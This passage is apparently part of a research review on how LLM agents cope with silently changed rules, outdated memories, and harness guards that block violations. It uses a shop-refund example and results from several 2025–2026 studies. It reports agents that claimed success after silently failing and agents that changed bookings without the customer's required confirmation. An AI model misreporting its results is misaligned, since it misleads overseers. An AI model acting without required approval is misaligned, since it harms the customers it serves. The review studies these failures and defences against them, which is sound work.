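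Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested one change of wording, adding a one-sentence reason to each command. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model tested, and they suggest that a reason may lead the model to treat the rule as debatable. But an unexplained command can also fail. In one of Letta's examples, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a legitimate stored instruction for an attack planted in its memory and deleted it. Recording who set the $200 limit and when might prevent this mistake without giving a reason for the rule, but neither study tested this.

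## When a rule changes without notice

Suppose the shop changes its refund limit without telling the agent. If the new limit is higher, the agent may never find out. It keeps asking for approval of $140 refunds and getting it, so nothing fails. If the new limit is lower, the agent will eventually get an error, but errors have other causes too.

### How many failures should it take?

For months, the agent has paid refunds below $100 without approval. Today the payment system rejects an $80 refund with the message "request declined". The failure may be noise, such as a brief fault in the payment system. The agent may have misapplied the rule, for example by missing that the customer had paid with a gift card. Or the shop may have lowered the limit to $50.

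Bayes' rule shows how far each failure should shift the agent's estimate. Assume the following:

- There is a 2% chance that the shop has lowered the limit since the last successful payment.
- If the limit is unchanged, 10% of these payments fail, half through faults and half because the agent misapplied the rule.
- If the shop has lowered the limit, 95% of them fail.

The odds that the limit has changed start at 0.02/0.98, or about 1 to 49. Each failure multiplies them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

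| Failures in a row | Probability that the limit has changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 99% |

After one failure, a fault and a misapplied rule each have a probability of 42%, so a rule change is the least likely of the three explanations, but it becomes the most likely after a second failure.

The number of failures that justifies dropping the rule also depends on how harmful each error is. If dropping a valid rule does harm D and keeping an invalid one does harm K, the agent should drop the rule once the probability of a change exceeds D/(D + K). If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50% and two failures are enough. If dropping a valid rule is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90% and the agent should wait for a third failure. At the refund desk, dropping the rule only means asking the supervisor about small refunds. If an unapproved payment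 is 19 times as harmful as a question, the threshold is 5% and the agent should start asking after one failure. If a harness deletes a rule after a fixed number of failures, that number implies a ratio between D and K, whether or not the developer considered it.

One successful payment divides the odds of a change in the limit by 18, so two failures followed by a success leave a 9% probability of a change. If the shop has a 1% chance of changing the limit each week and the agent hasn't paid a small refund for 20 weeks, the probability of a change is 18% before the next attempt, and one failure raises it to 68%.

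The table also assumes that failures are independent. If the agent retries within a minute, a fault that stopped the first payment will probably stop the second. Suppose that, after a first failure, the second attempt would fail 80% of the time even under the old limit. The probability that the limit has changed is then 19% after two failures, instead of 65%. The agent learns more by waiting, rereading the order or trying a different small refund than by immediately sending the same request again.

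### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

Psychologists have studied unannounced rule changes since the 1940s with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In a common version, a person matches 64 cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes after ten correct sorts in a row. A wrong sort is a perseverative error if it follows the previous rule and a non-perseverative error otherwise.

Even a perfect player makes perseverative errors, because the only sign of a rule change is the first "wrong" after it. The best strategy is to keep a rule after "right" and switch after "wrong". If each card can match only one attribute at a time, this produces one perseverative error per change. The player then guesses between the two remaining rules and is wrong half the time, which adds an average of half a non-perseverative error per change.

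Studies that gave the test to language models have reached conflicting conclusions. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that models adapted poorly. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reported that visual models were about as flexible as people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most models did better than people. A newer set of tests, presented in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), gave mixed results.

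| Study | Models | Written reasoning before each answer | Models' result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Six open models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | No | 27–44% correct | 70–80% correct in earlier studies |
| Hao and colleagues, text cards | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.3–0.5 rules completed | 4.7 |
| Hao and colleagues, text cards | The same three | Yes | 4.6–5.0 rules completed | 4.7 |
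| Li and colleagues | The same three, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | By default in the last two | Four beat people, one matched them | 120 participants |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Best models match or beat people on text, most do worse on images | 11 participants |

The prompt explains much of the conflict. Hao and colleagues changed only the prompt between the two text conditions, and the same models went from completing almost no rules to completing about as many as people. Because the models had probably read about the test in training, the researchers also disguised it as a task about classifying alien planetary systems, and the results followed the same pattern. De Langis and colleagues prevented written reasoning because people take such tests under time pressure, with little time to deliberate. This makes the comparison with people fairer in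 one way, but an agent handling refunds has no reason to answer without thinking.

Differences between models may explain some of the remaining difference in results. None of these studies gave the six open models the prompt that helped the commercial ones, so the open models' low scores could reflect weaker models as well as missing reasoning. But three of the models Li and colleagues tested were the ones that failed in Hao and colleagues' study when they answered directly. In each round, Li and colleagues gave the model a record of its past choices and their outcomes. Changing the temperature, scoring, scenario or assigned role made little difference to GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues did not compare answers with and without written reasoning.

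A model can also make few perseverative errors without adapting to a new rule. Hao and colleagues changed the rule only after ten correct sorts in a row, so a model that never found the first rule never faced a change. With image cards and no reasoning, the models averaged only 1.7 to 6.2 perseverative errors, fewer than the 6.3 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made in its best condition, because in most runs they had no old rule to keep following.

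The runs in which a model found a rule are more informative because only they could contain perseverative errors. With text cards and no reasoning, each of the three models completed one rule in about three to five of its ten runs. The published averages therefore imply about 25 to 39 perseverative errors in each of those runs, out of roughly 45 to 52 remaining cards. The models mostly kept following the old rule despite repeatedly being told "wrong".

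By contrast, Li and colleagues' finding that most models made more perseverative than non-perseverative errors is not evidence of inflexibility. For the reason given above, even a perfect player makes twice as many perseverative errors as non-perseverative ones. The perseverative share of errors therefore rises as a player improves, so the number of perseverative errors per rule change is a better measure.

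Haznitrama and colleagues used a broader measure, which was how often a model returns to any rule that feedback has shown to be wrong since the last change. When weaker models sorted images, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to a rule that had already failed. Automatic notes restating the current guess and the feedback so far tended to help with the harder image cards, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance. The prompt already contained the full history, so any benefit came from organising the information rather than adding to it.

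On this evidence, recent models can abandon an old rule when they reason in text and are told "right" or "wrong" after every choice. However, the test has only three or four possible rules, and in at least two of the studies the instructions warned that the rule could change. An agent at work may face more possible rules and get no such warning.

### Hidden rules and falling scores

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this help. It has 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, an agent sees cases described by several fields and chooses one of four actions, ordered from weak to strong. A hidden rule determines how well each action scores. The rule might, for example, add up several risk factors or require all of them to exceed a threshold.

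The agent can invent test cases, called probes, and see how every action would score on them. It decides when and how often to probe. The real cases come in batches, and the agent learns its scores after each batch. The harness then removes the cases and chosen actions from the conversation but keeps the scores and probe results. At some point, the rule changes without notice. One field stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses.

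The researchers tested eight models on a scale where random choices average 0% and perfect choices get 100%. Over whole episodes, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Sol 61.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 8.1%. Two models were near chance even before the rule changed, so their scores had little room to fall. The other six fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier levels.

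The initial fall is weak evidence of inflexibility, because an agent could avoid it only by probing again between the change and the next batch, before any score had dropped. The remaining gap is more informative, but it lacks a baseline, since an agent that had seen only the new rule for the same number of batches might not have reached the earlier level either. Wang and colleagues did run episodes without a change, and the average score over whole episodes was 6.2 points higher in those. The difference was 14.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and there was almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol.

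More direct evidence comes from asking the agents to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. Agents identified a new relevant field more often than a reversed effect. In 17.7% of episodes they identified both parts of the replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1%. A reversal may be harder to detect because the agent is already using the right field and has to revise the effect it assigned to that field.

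Agents that repeated old probes after the change were more likely to recognise what had changed, as the refund example suggests. Repeating a probe keeps the case the same, so a different result suggests that the rule has changed. But more probing did not help in itself. When the researchers forced agents to probe, the average number of distinct probes per episode rose from 33.9 to 53.8, and the average score fell by 2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more old probes than Gemini 3.8 Flash (16.0 against 10.3 per episode) but scored lower at identifying the change (44.5% against 63.7%).

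### Changes that produce no error

The agents in AdaExploreBench could see their scores drop, but *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied changes that produce no failure signal. Six models worked with a small calendar, task list and mail service, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If the agent uses the wrong name, the calendar accepts the request, ignores the field and stores an event with no participants.

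Agents in two groups first completed a task successfully, then received a similar one. Both tasks ran on the same version for the group with valid experience, while the version changed between tasks for the group with outdated experience. A third group had no earlier task. The study included 12,624 episodes and tested every change in both directions.

In one setting, the documentation was incomplete. For example, it might define priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 is highest. The earlier request had included this information, but the final request did not. The table compares this setting with three that had complete documentation. "Lookups" is the share of runs in which the agent searched the documentation before its first change to the stored data.

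| Where the agent could find the new usage | Success, no experience | Success, valid experience | Success, outdated experience | Lookups, no experience | Lookups, outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere before acting (incomplete documentation) | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |
| Only in the documentation (field or value) | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
| In the tool definition in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |
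| Only in the documentation (meaning of a number) | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |

The 23% in the first row makes the agents look worse than they were. Agents without experience had to guess and were often right, while agents with outdated experience all began with the old meaning, which was always wrong. They had no way to know beforehand that the meaning had changed, and reusing a method that has just worked is usually sensible. Their avoidable mistake was not checking the result, since every service had a tool that showed what it had stored.

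The failures in the third row are harder to excuse because the current tool definition listed "guests", which agents without experience used every time. Many agents with outdated experience still wrote "attendees". One model wrote in its reasoning that the definition no longer listed a field, but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

The agents usually reported success when they failed. With outdated experience and complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, 405 of 438 did, and in only 12 runs, the agent told the user that the change had not taken effect.

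None of these agents received an error, so the failures are not repeated violations. The study measures how readily an agent reuses old knowledge, not whether it ignores feedback.

Agents did worse the more outdated experience they had. With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 46% of final tasks after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. Outdated experience also hurt performance when it came from a memory file or a reusable script instead of the same conversation, but by less.

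Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and a notice of an update | 50% | Not tested |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | Not tested |
| The same instruction in the final request | 99% | 25% |
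| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored result after every change | 79% | Not tested |

Agents learned from the update notice that something had changed, but not what. Few looked it up, so announcing a change may achieve little unless the announcement includes the new rule. Where an instruction was placed mattered a great deal. When it was in the system prompt, agents read the documentation in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones. One model wrote in its reasoning that it already knew the format from its previous search.

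Checking the result was the only remedy that worked well in both settings, but it took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every change without being told to. With outdated experience, it succeeded in 100% of tasks when the tool definition was typed and the documentation complete, and in 93% when the documentation was incomplete.

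One of these conditions comes close to testing whether agents ignore feedback. The service returned the stored result after every change, so the agents could see right after creating an event that it had no participants. They still failed in 77 runs. In 59 of those, the returned result showed the error and the agent made no further attempt to fix it.

The researchers also found that success depended on who wrote the agent's history. When they wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 88% of final tasks, because they copied the check as well as the call. Agents with their own histories, which often lacked that step, succeeded in 46%. A researcher who writes histories by hand and includes such checks could therefore miss most of the effect. These results also suggest storing the check with the method, for example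 "pay refunds below $100 directly, then confirm that the payment went through".

### Memories that keep an old rule alive

Even when an agent receives feedback after each action, its memory system can slow it down. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that had to learn unstated rules about which objects to move and where to put them. The robots were told only whether each action was acceptable.

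Their method, the scope ladder, first looks for a nearly identical past situation. If it finds one, it uses the remembered verdict. Otherwise, it combines predictions from its memory of past situations, from about 1,800 explicit candidate rules and from a simple statistical model. It updates the candidate rules much as in the refund example, assuming that 5% of verdicts are misleading and that the rule has a small chance of changing before each job. The researchers compared the ladder, which is not a language model, with language-model agents.

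In one comparison, the other agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and could retrieve past cases and edit its own written rules. In another, it was an adaptation of CarryOn, a robot assistant with editable memories of the user and the scene. Each comparison included 30 jobs after a silent rule change.

| Comparison | Method | Jobs completed acceptably after the change | Wrong actions attempted after the change |
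|---|---|---|---|
| First | Scope ladder | 21 of 30 | 9 |
| First | GPT-6.1 Sol agent | 23 of 30 | 4 |
| Second | Scope ladder | 17 of 30 | 9 |
| Second | CarryOn adaptation | 22 of 30 | 5 |

When the rule stayed the same, the ladder completed 56 of 60 jobs and CarryOn completed 49. This fits a method that relies heavily on past verdicts, although CarryOn also lost some jobs to a time limit. Each comparison is small, with 30 jobs from only three sequences. Some actions were also acceptable under both the old and the new rule, so a completed job doesn't prove that the agent had adapted.

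A larger simulation without robot movements shows more clearly that old memories do the most harm when a new situation looks exactly like an old one. After a silent change, the ladder did slightly worse than a simple memory of past verdicts when situations repeated, scoring 0.298 against 0.317 on a scale that rewards acceptable actions and penalises wrong ones. When every situation was new and both methods were allowed to ask questions, the ladder scored 0.167 higher than the simple memory.

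Zhang and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the system delete earlier approvals of an action when someone rejects the same action in a situation that looks the same. The system never deleted anything when the requirement was stable, so the remedy did no harm there. After a change, it raised the score from 0.351 to 0.378, closing about 5% of the gap to a method that knew the true rule, which scored 0.883. Each deletion affects only one remembered situation, and the researchers found no evidence that outdated memories caused all of the remaining errors.

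*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a starker case of outdated memory, in which the right tool for a type of task changes without notice and later changes back. Each memory system faced 40 tasks while the old answer was fully reversed.

| Memory system | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 21.0% |
| Keeps the latest successful answer | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
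| Clears all its memory after detecting failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA, which retires contradicted entries | 95.0% |

Keeping everything was worse than having no memory. Keeping only the latest success was no better, because the system continued to use the old tool, never succeeded with a new one, and so never replaced the old entry. An agent that records only what worked could get stuck in the same way.

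TEPA groups entries by subject and counts the evidence for and against each. With s confirmations and f contradictions, its estimate that an entry is still valid is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA can retire an entry when this value falls below 0.3. That test alone would be far too slow for an established rule. After 20 confirmations, it would take 49 contradictions to retire the rule, compared with two or three failures in the refund example. The formula treats all evidence as being about one unchanging fact, whereas the refund example allows for a rule that used to be right and is now wrong. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 34%. If only the last three outcomes count, two failures are enough. In the simulation, TEPA made about two errors per reversal before it recovered.

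A fixed program chose the actions in this simulation, so the 95% is not a result for language agents. Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on questions about facts that later statements had replaced. It answered 58.3% correctly when the memory kept everything, and 89.0% both with TEPA and when each new fact overwrote the old one. Overwriting is enough when the new fact is stated outright, while TEPA's more elaborate bookkeeping helps when the agent has to infer a change from failures.

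TEPA also has to recognise that two pieces of evidence concern the same subject. The simulation supplied this information, and when the researchers corrupted 20% of it, success during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. The shop's agent would have to connect a note about approvals above $100 with a declined $80 payment, even though the error message mentions neither approvals nor limits.

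## Blocking repeats outside the model

A note or a trained lesson can only change what the model is likely to do. The harness runs every tool call, so it can block one. If it blocks every refund above $100 that has no recorded approval, the shop's agent can't repeat the violation, whether or not it remembers the supervisor's message.

### From one refund to a check

The harness, or someone reviewing its records, first has to detect the violation, for example with a nightly audit for large refunds made without approval. The next step is to write a condition that a program can check before a payment. A model that drafts this condition from one case may make it apply to refunds for headphones instead of refunds above $100, so the draft needs a test.

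A program can test each condition on old records, without running the agent again, by working out which past refunds the condition would have blocked. Suppose the shop has records of 10 violations and 200 permitted refunds.

| Block the refund if | Violations blocked | Permitted refunds blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The goods are headphones | 2 of 10 | 25 of 200 |
| The amount is above $100 | 10 of 10 | 50 of 200 |
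| The amount is above $100 and there is no approval | 10 of 10 | 0 of 200 |

Only the third condition is good enough to enforce. The harness evaluates it before each refund and, if it blocks the refund, gives the agent the reason. When the shop changes the rule, someone has to revise or remove the check.

Such checks are only as reliable as the conditions they test. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a program that searched commands for forbidden text. In normal work, it blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders. But it missed a destructive command when extra options separated the words it looked for, and it blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study by Kekatos and colleagues in which general-purpose rules triggered in 29.3% of harmless runs. *VEPA* (2026) applies fixed rules to structured records of an agent's actions, but a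 language model fills in those records, so an error in them could still lead to a wrong decision.

### Rules built from failed runs

In *MetaAct*, Zhao and colleagues automated most of these steps. A language model reads failed and successful runs, picks from six kinds of rule and fills in the details. A fixed program then turns the result into a guard, code that checks each action before it runs. One kind of rule requires one action to come before another, the same form as "get approval before paying." In the science simulation, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the episode.

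The system tests each guard on recorded runs. To pass, a guard must block something in at least 30% of the failed runs. It may block at most 10% of the actions in successful runs and at most 15% of useful actions in a wider set that includes the better failed runs. In an early trial, the model saw only failed runs when it wrote the rule, and the resulting guard wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful shopping runs.

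The main experiment compared the same rules as text and as guards. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit.

| Condition | Science: runs with a violation | Science: score | Shopping: runs with a violation | Shopping: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 70% | 44.5 | 40% | – |
| Rule in the prompt | 70% | 44.3 | 39% | +0.1 or +3.3, depending on the version |
| Rule enforced | 0% | 54.6 | 1% | +8.0 |

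Complete success was less common. With guards, the agent fully completed 36.7% of science tasks and 27% of shopping tasks. The base rate for shopping tasks was 22%.

The measurement partly guaranteed the 0% result, because Zhao and colleagues used the same guard to block violations and to detect them. In a separate test of the system's components, the full method had a violation rate of 16.7%, perhaps because that test counted violations differently. The higher scores are better evidence that the guards helped, because the scores don't depend on the guard's definition of a violation.

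Explaining the rule at the moment of a violation worked less reliably than blocking the action. When a guard blocked an action, the agent saw the exact rule and had two more tries. It then complied in 88.1% of shopping cases but only 35.1% of science cases. With GPT-4.1-mini, showing the rule without blocking the action raised the science score by 5.7 points but left some violations, while doing both raised it by 8.6 points and left none.

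The agent can also acquire guards as it works. Over 100 consecutive shopping tasks, violations occurred in 31% of runs without learning, 35% with written lessons and 13% with guards. The 13% includes early runs from before the system had any guards.

The system turned failures into guards for only 10 of 30 types of science task, and 71% of rejected candidate guards blocked nothing in the failed runs they were meant to prevent. Too many guards can also leave an agent unable to act. In a stress test, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% with each task's own rules to 51% with many overlapping ones.

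### A list of failed actions

Shahmansoori (2026) goes further and claims that repeats are impossible. This paper shares the short title *PRECEPT* with the study by Guo and colleagues. The system describes a situation with a set of codes, then sorts and joins them into a key, such as "HEADPHONES+OVER-100". If it finds exactly the same key in memory, it uses the stored solution. This avoids confusing similar cases, but someone first has to turn $140 into "OVER-100", which requires knowing that $100 is the threshold.

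When an action fails, the system adds it to a list of forbidden actions for that key. It checks the list before every later action, so the probability of a repeat is zero. The proof assumes the default settings, under which the program never falls back on a random choice and never retries failures it classifies as temporary but avoidable, such as congestion. Timeouts are exempt from the ban because a retry may work. The system must also recognise the action and the situation when they recur. If the same refund receives a different key, the list does not apply. Gumaan's ban on the exact text of a failed call had a similar gap because models could reword the call.

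The guarantee covers failed actions, but a stored solution can also become outdated. The system deletes a stored rule after two consecutive failures. Shahmansoori's formula for the chance that an outdated rule survives two encounters is

(1 − d)²

where d is the chance of detecting each failure. With d at 95% for this system and 60% for agents that store written lessons, the formula gives 0.25% and 16%, a 64-fold difference. Both detection rates are assumptions, not measurements.

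The formula also does not fit the deletion rule, because it gives the chance of missing both failures, while the system must detect both before it deletes anything. An outdated rule therefore survives two encounters with probability 1 − d², where d is the detection rate. That is 9.8% when d is 95% and 64% when d is 60%. Even with the assumed detection rates, the advantage is less than sevenfold.

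An experiment tested how well the system adapts. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini learned which of four ports to use under various shipping conditions, and then the researcher changed the correct port for nearly all of them. Each agent faced every condition four more times. The table shows how often its first choice of port was correct.

| Encounter after the change | PRECEPT | ExpeL (written insights) | Full Reflexion (self-criticisms) |
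|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28.3% | 35.7% | 40.0% |
| Second | 72.7% | 53.3% | 43.7% |
| Third | 75.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Fourth | 83.3% | 77.1% | 43.8% |

The abstract reports "+55.0pp drift recovery" with p = 0.031, but the two figures come from different comparisons. The 55 points are PRECEPT's own rise from 28.3% to 83.3%. The p-value is for the difference between PRECEPT and Full Reflexion at the fourth encounter, using the eight runs that finished. PRECEPT's rise was large partly because it started lowest of the three, as expected of a system that applies outdated answers exactly. ExpeL rose by 41 points and finished only 6 points behind PRECEPT, with intervals of about 30 points either way.

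The two-failure deletion may not explain much of the recovery either. At the first encounter, PRECEPT found the right port after retries in 72.7% of cases. At the second, its first choice was right in 72.7% of cases. In a second set of tasks, about connecting software services, both figures were 37.5%. These matching rates suggest that PRECEPT recovered mostly by storing whatever worked on a retry.

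### The cost of perfect compliance

An agent that never breaks a rule may still do its job worse. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested a method that hides tools from an agent until it is allowed to use them. In one example, a refund agent must verify the customer's identity and propose an amount before a refund. The agent can then request approval, but only a person can grant it.

The experiment used 50 airline customer-service tasks. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes a booking. Simulated customers resisted the first request for confirmation, telling the agent to "just do it and stop asking", but would say yes if the agent asked again. The standard agent had the policy in its prompt and access to every tool, while the Concordat agent could not see the tools that change bookings until the customer said yes.

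| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the search for "yes" or a similar word that unlocked the tools also decided whether a change counted as confirmed. That search would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's violations are still real evidence, because Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the flagged changes and found only two borderline cases.

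With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer runs than the standard agent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a person after repeated refusals, while the standard agent had made the change without permission. Sikaroudi then added instructions to explain that a clear yes was needed and to ask again. With these instructions, the Concordat agent on gpt-4.1 transferred fewer customers than the standard agent (7 against 11). Because the model also changed, the experiment can't show how much the instructions helped.

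The pass rates also make enforcement look worse than it was, because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the booking. In the first round with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still passed. If the same share of such tasks passed across all three rounds, about 18 of the standard agent's 112 passes broke the rule. About 94 would then have followed it, fewer than the Concordat agent's 105 passes.

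Blocking can even improve task success when the forbidden action would have ruined the task. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks on tool calls stopped changes that would have silently corrupted a database. The thermometer rule probably helped for a similar reason.

### Lessons shown only after a failure

The transferred customers show that an agent needs to know what to do after a block. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives such help only when something goes wrong. It checks the agent's last five steps for loops and unsupported reasoning. When it diagnoses a problem, it shows the agent at most five lessons from similar failures. It then checks whether the agent recovers over the next ten steps, and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovers. When an action has an invalid format, Sentry works more like a block and asks for a replacement.

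To measure the effect of this help, Ji and colleagues copied runs at 200 points where Sentry had diagnosed a problem. They gave one copy the help and let the other continue alone. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with help in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and tied in 101.

In online shopping, the agent's average reward was 0.364 when it saw lessons only after a failure, but 0.296 when its prompt also always included the full collection. Removing Sentry's check for whether the agent needed help did more harm. In a separate test, this lowered the reward from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent without Sentry. Storing lessons without verified recovery lowered the reward from 0.468 to 0.343.

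These results concern recovery and task success, not repeated violations. The main experiments used a 9-billion-parameter model, which also judged whether the agent had recovered, although people agreed with 81.8% of a sample of those judgments. Sentry reacts mainly after a failure, which is too late to prevent an unapproved refund. A shop could combine the two approaches by blocking the payment and then showing the agent a lesson on how to request approval. Zhao and colleagues combine a guard with a message, which is a simple version of this.

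### When a blocked action becomes allowed

Suppose the shop raises its limit to $200, but the harness still blocks unapproved refunds above $100. The agent then sends every $140 refund to the supervisor unnecessarily, and a record of violations would not show this.

The block also removes the evidence that could show it is out of date. A $140 refund is blocked whether the limit is $100 or $200, so the outcome doesn't indicate whether the limit has changed. If the shop has a 1% chance of changing the limit each week, the chance that it changes within a year is 41%, and the harness may have no evidence of the change.

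For the same reason, deleting a rule after two failures works for instructions but not for prohibitions. "Ship through Hamburg" fails visibly when the port closes, but an agent following "never ship through Hamburg" sees no failure when the port reopens, because it never tries the port. Shahmansoori's PRECEPT stores both kinds of memory. Its published deletion procedure removes the stored solution but not the list of failed actions, which carries over between episodes. An action that failed under the old rule could therefore remain forbidden after it becomes correct. This did not prevent PRECEPT from finding the right port every time at the fourth encounter in the shipping experiment, but the paper does not test the problem separately.

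Giving each block an expiry date would limit how long an outdated block can last, but violations may return if the rule still applies. An agent with a baseline violation rate of 45% would make about nine unapproved payments in the next 20 refunds above $100. None of these studies tested expiry dates. *MetaAct* includes a monitor that removes a guard if it has not proved useful after four uses, but only 2 of the 23 science guards were used that often, and the monitor played no part in the reported results.

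The harness could instead retest the block periodically. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests labelling each rule with the model that made it necessary and a retest date. The retest would be a replay like those he ran on five old failures. Those 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, but three runs per condition are too few to justify retiring a block that prevents serious harm.

Such a replay can show that a newer model no longer needs the block, but not that the shop has changed its policy. To detect a policy change, the harness has to test the current rule, and a trial payment may not be enough. The agent's first $140 refund went through without an error, and only the supervisor objected, so a successful payment today would not prove that the limit had risen.

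The rule's owner therefore has to keep the block current. In *TellOnce*, Zhou and colleagues remove a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it, and they test each new automatic check on generated examples before using it. *VEPA*'s definition of a conflict could help the owner find outdated blocks. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions about the same action. For example, a new permission to pay up to $200 would conflict with the old block over a $140 refund. But Zhou and colleagues froze the stored rules before their main tests, so their results do not show how well owners keep rules current.

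Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's records suggest that owners add rules more readily than they remove them. He had to approve every change, yet the written rules in his repository grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. Two days later he cut them by hand to 11,877 words, but by day 41 they had grown to 15,122. Most of this text was advice rather than blocks, but blocks need the same upkeep. The shop could reduce that work by having the check read the current limit from the policy record the supervisor already edits.
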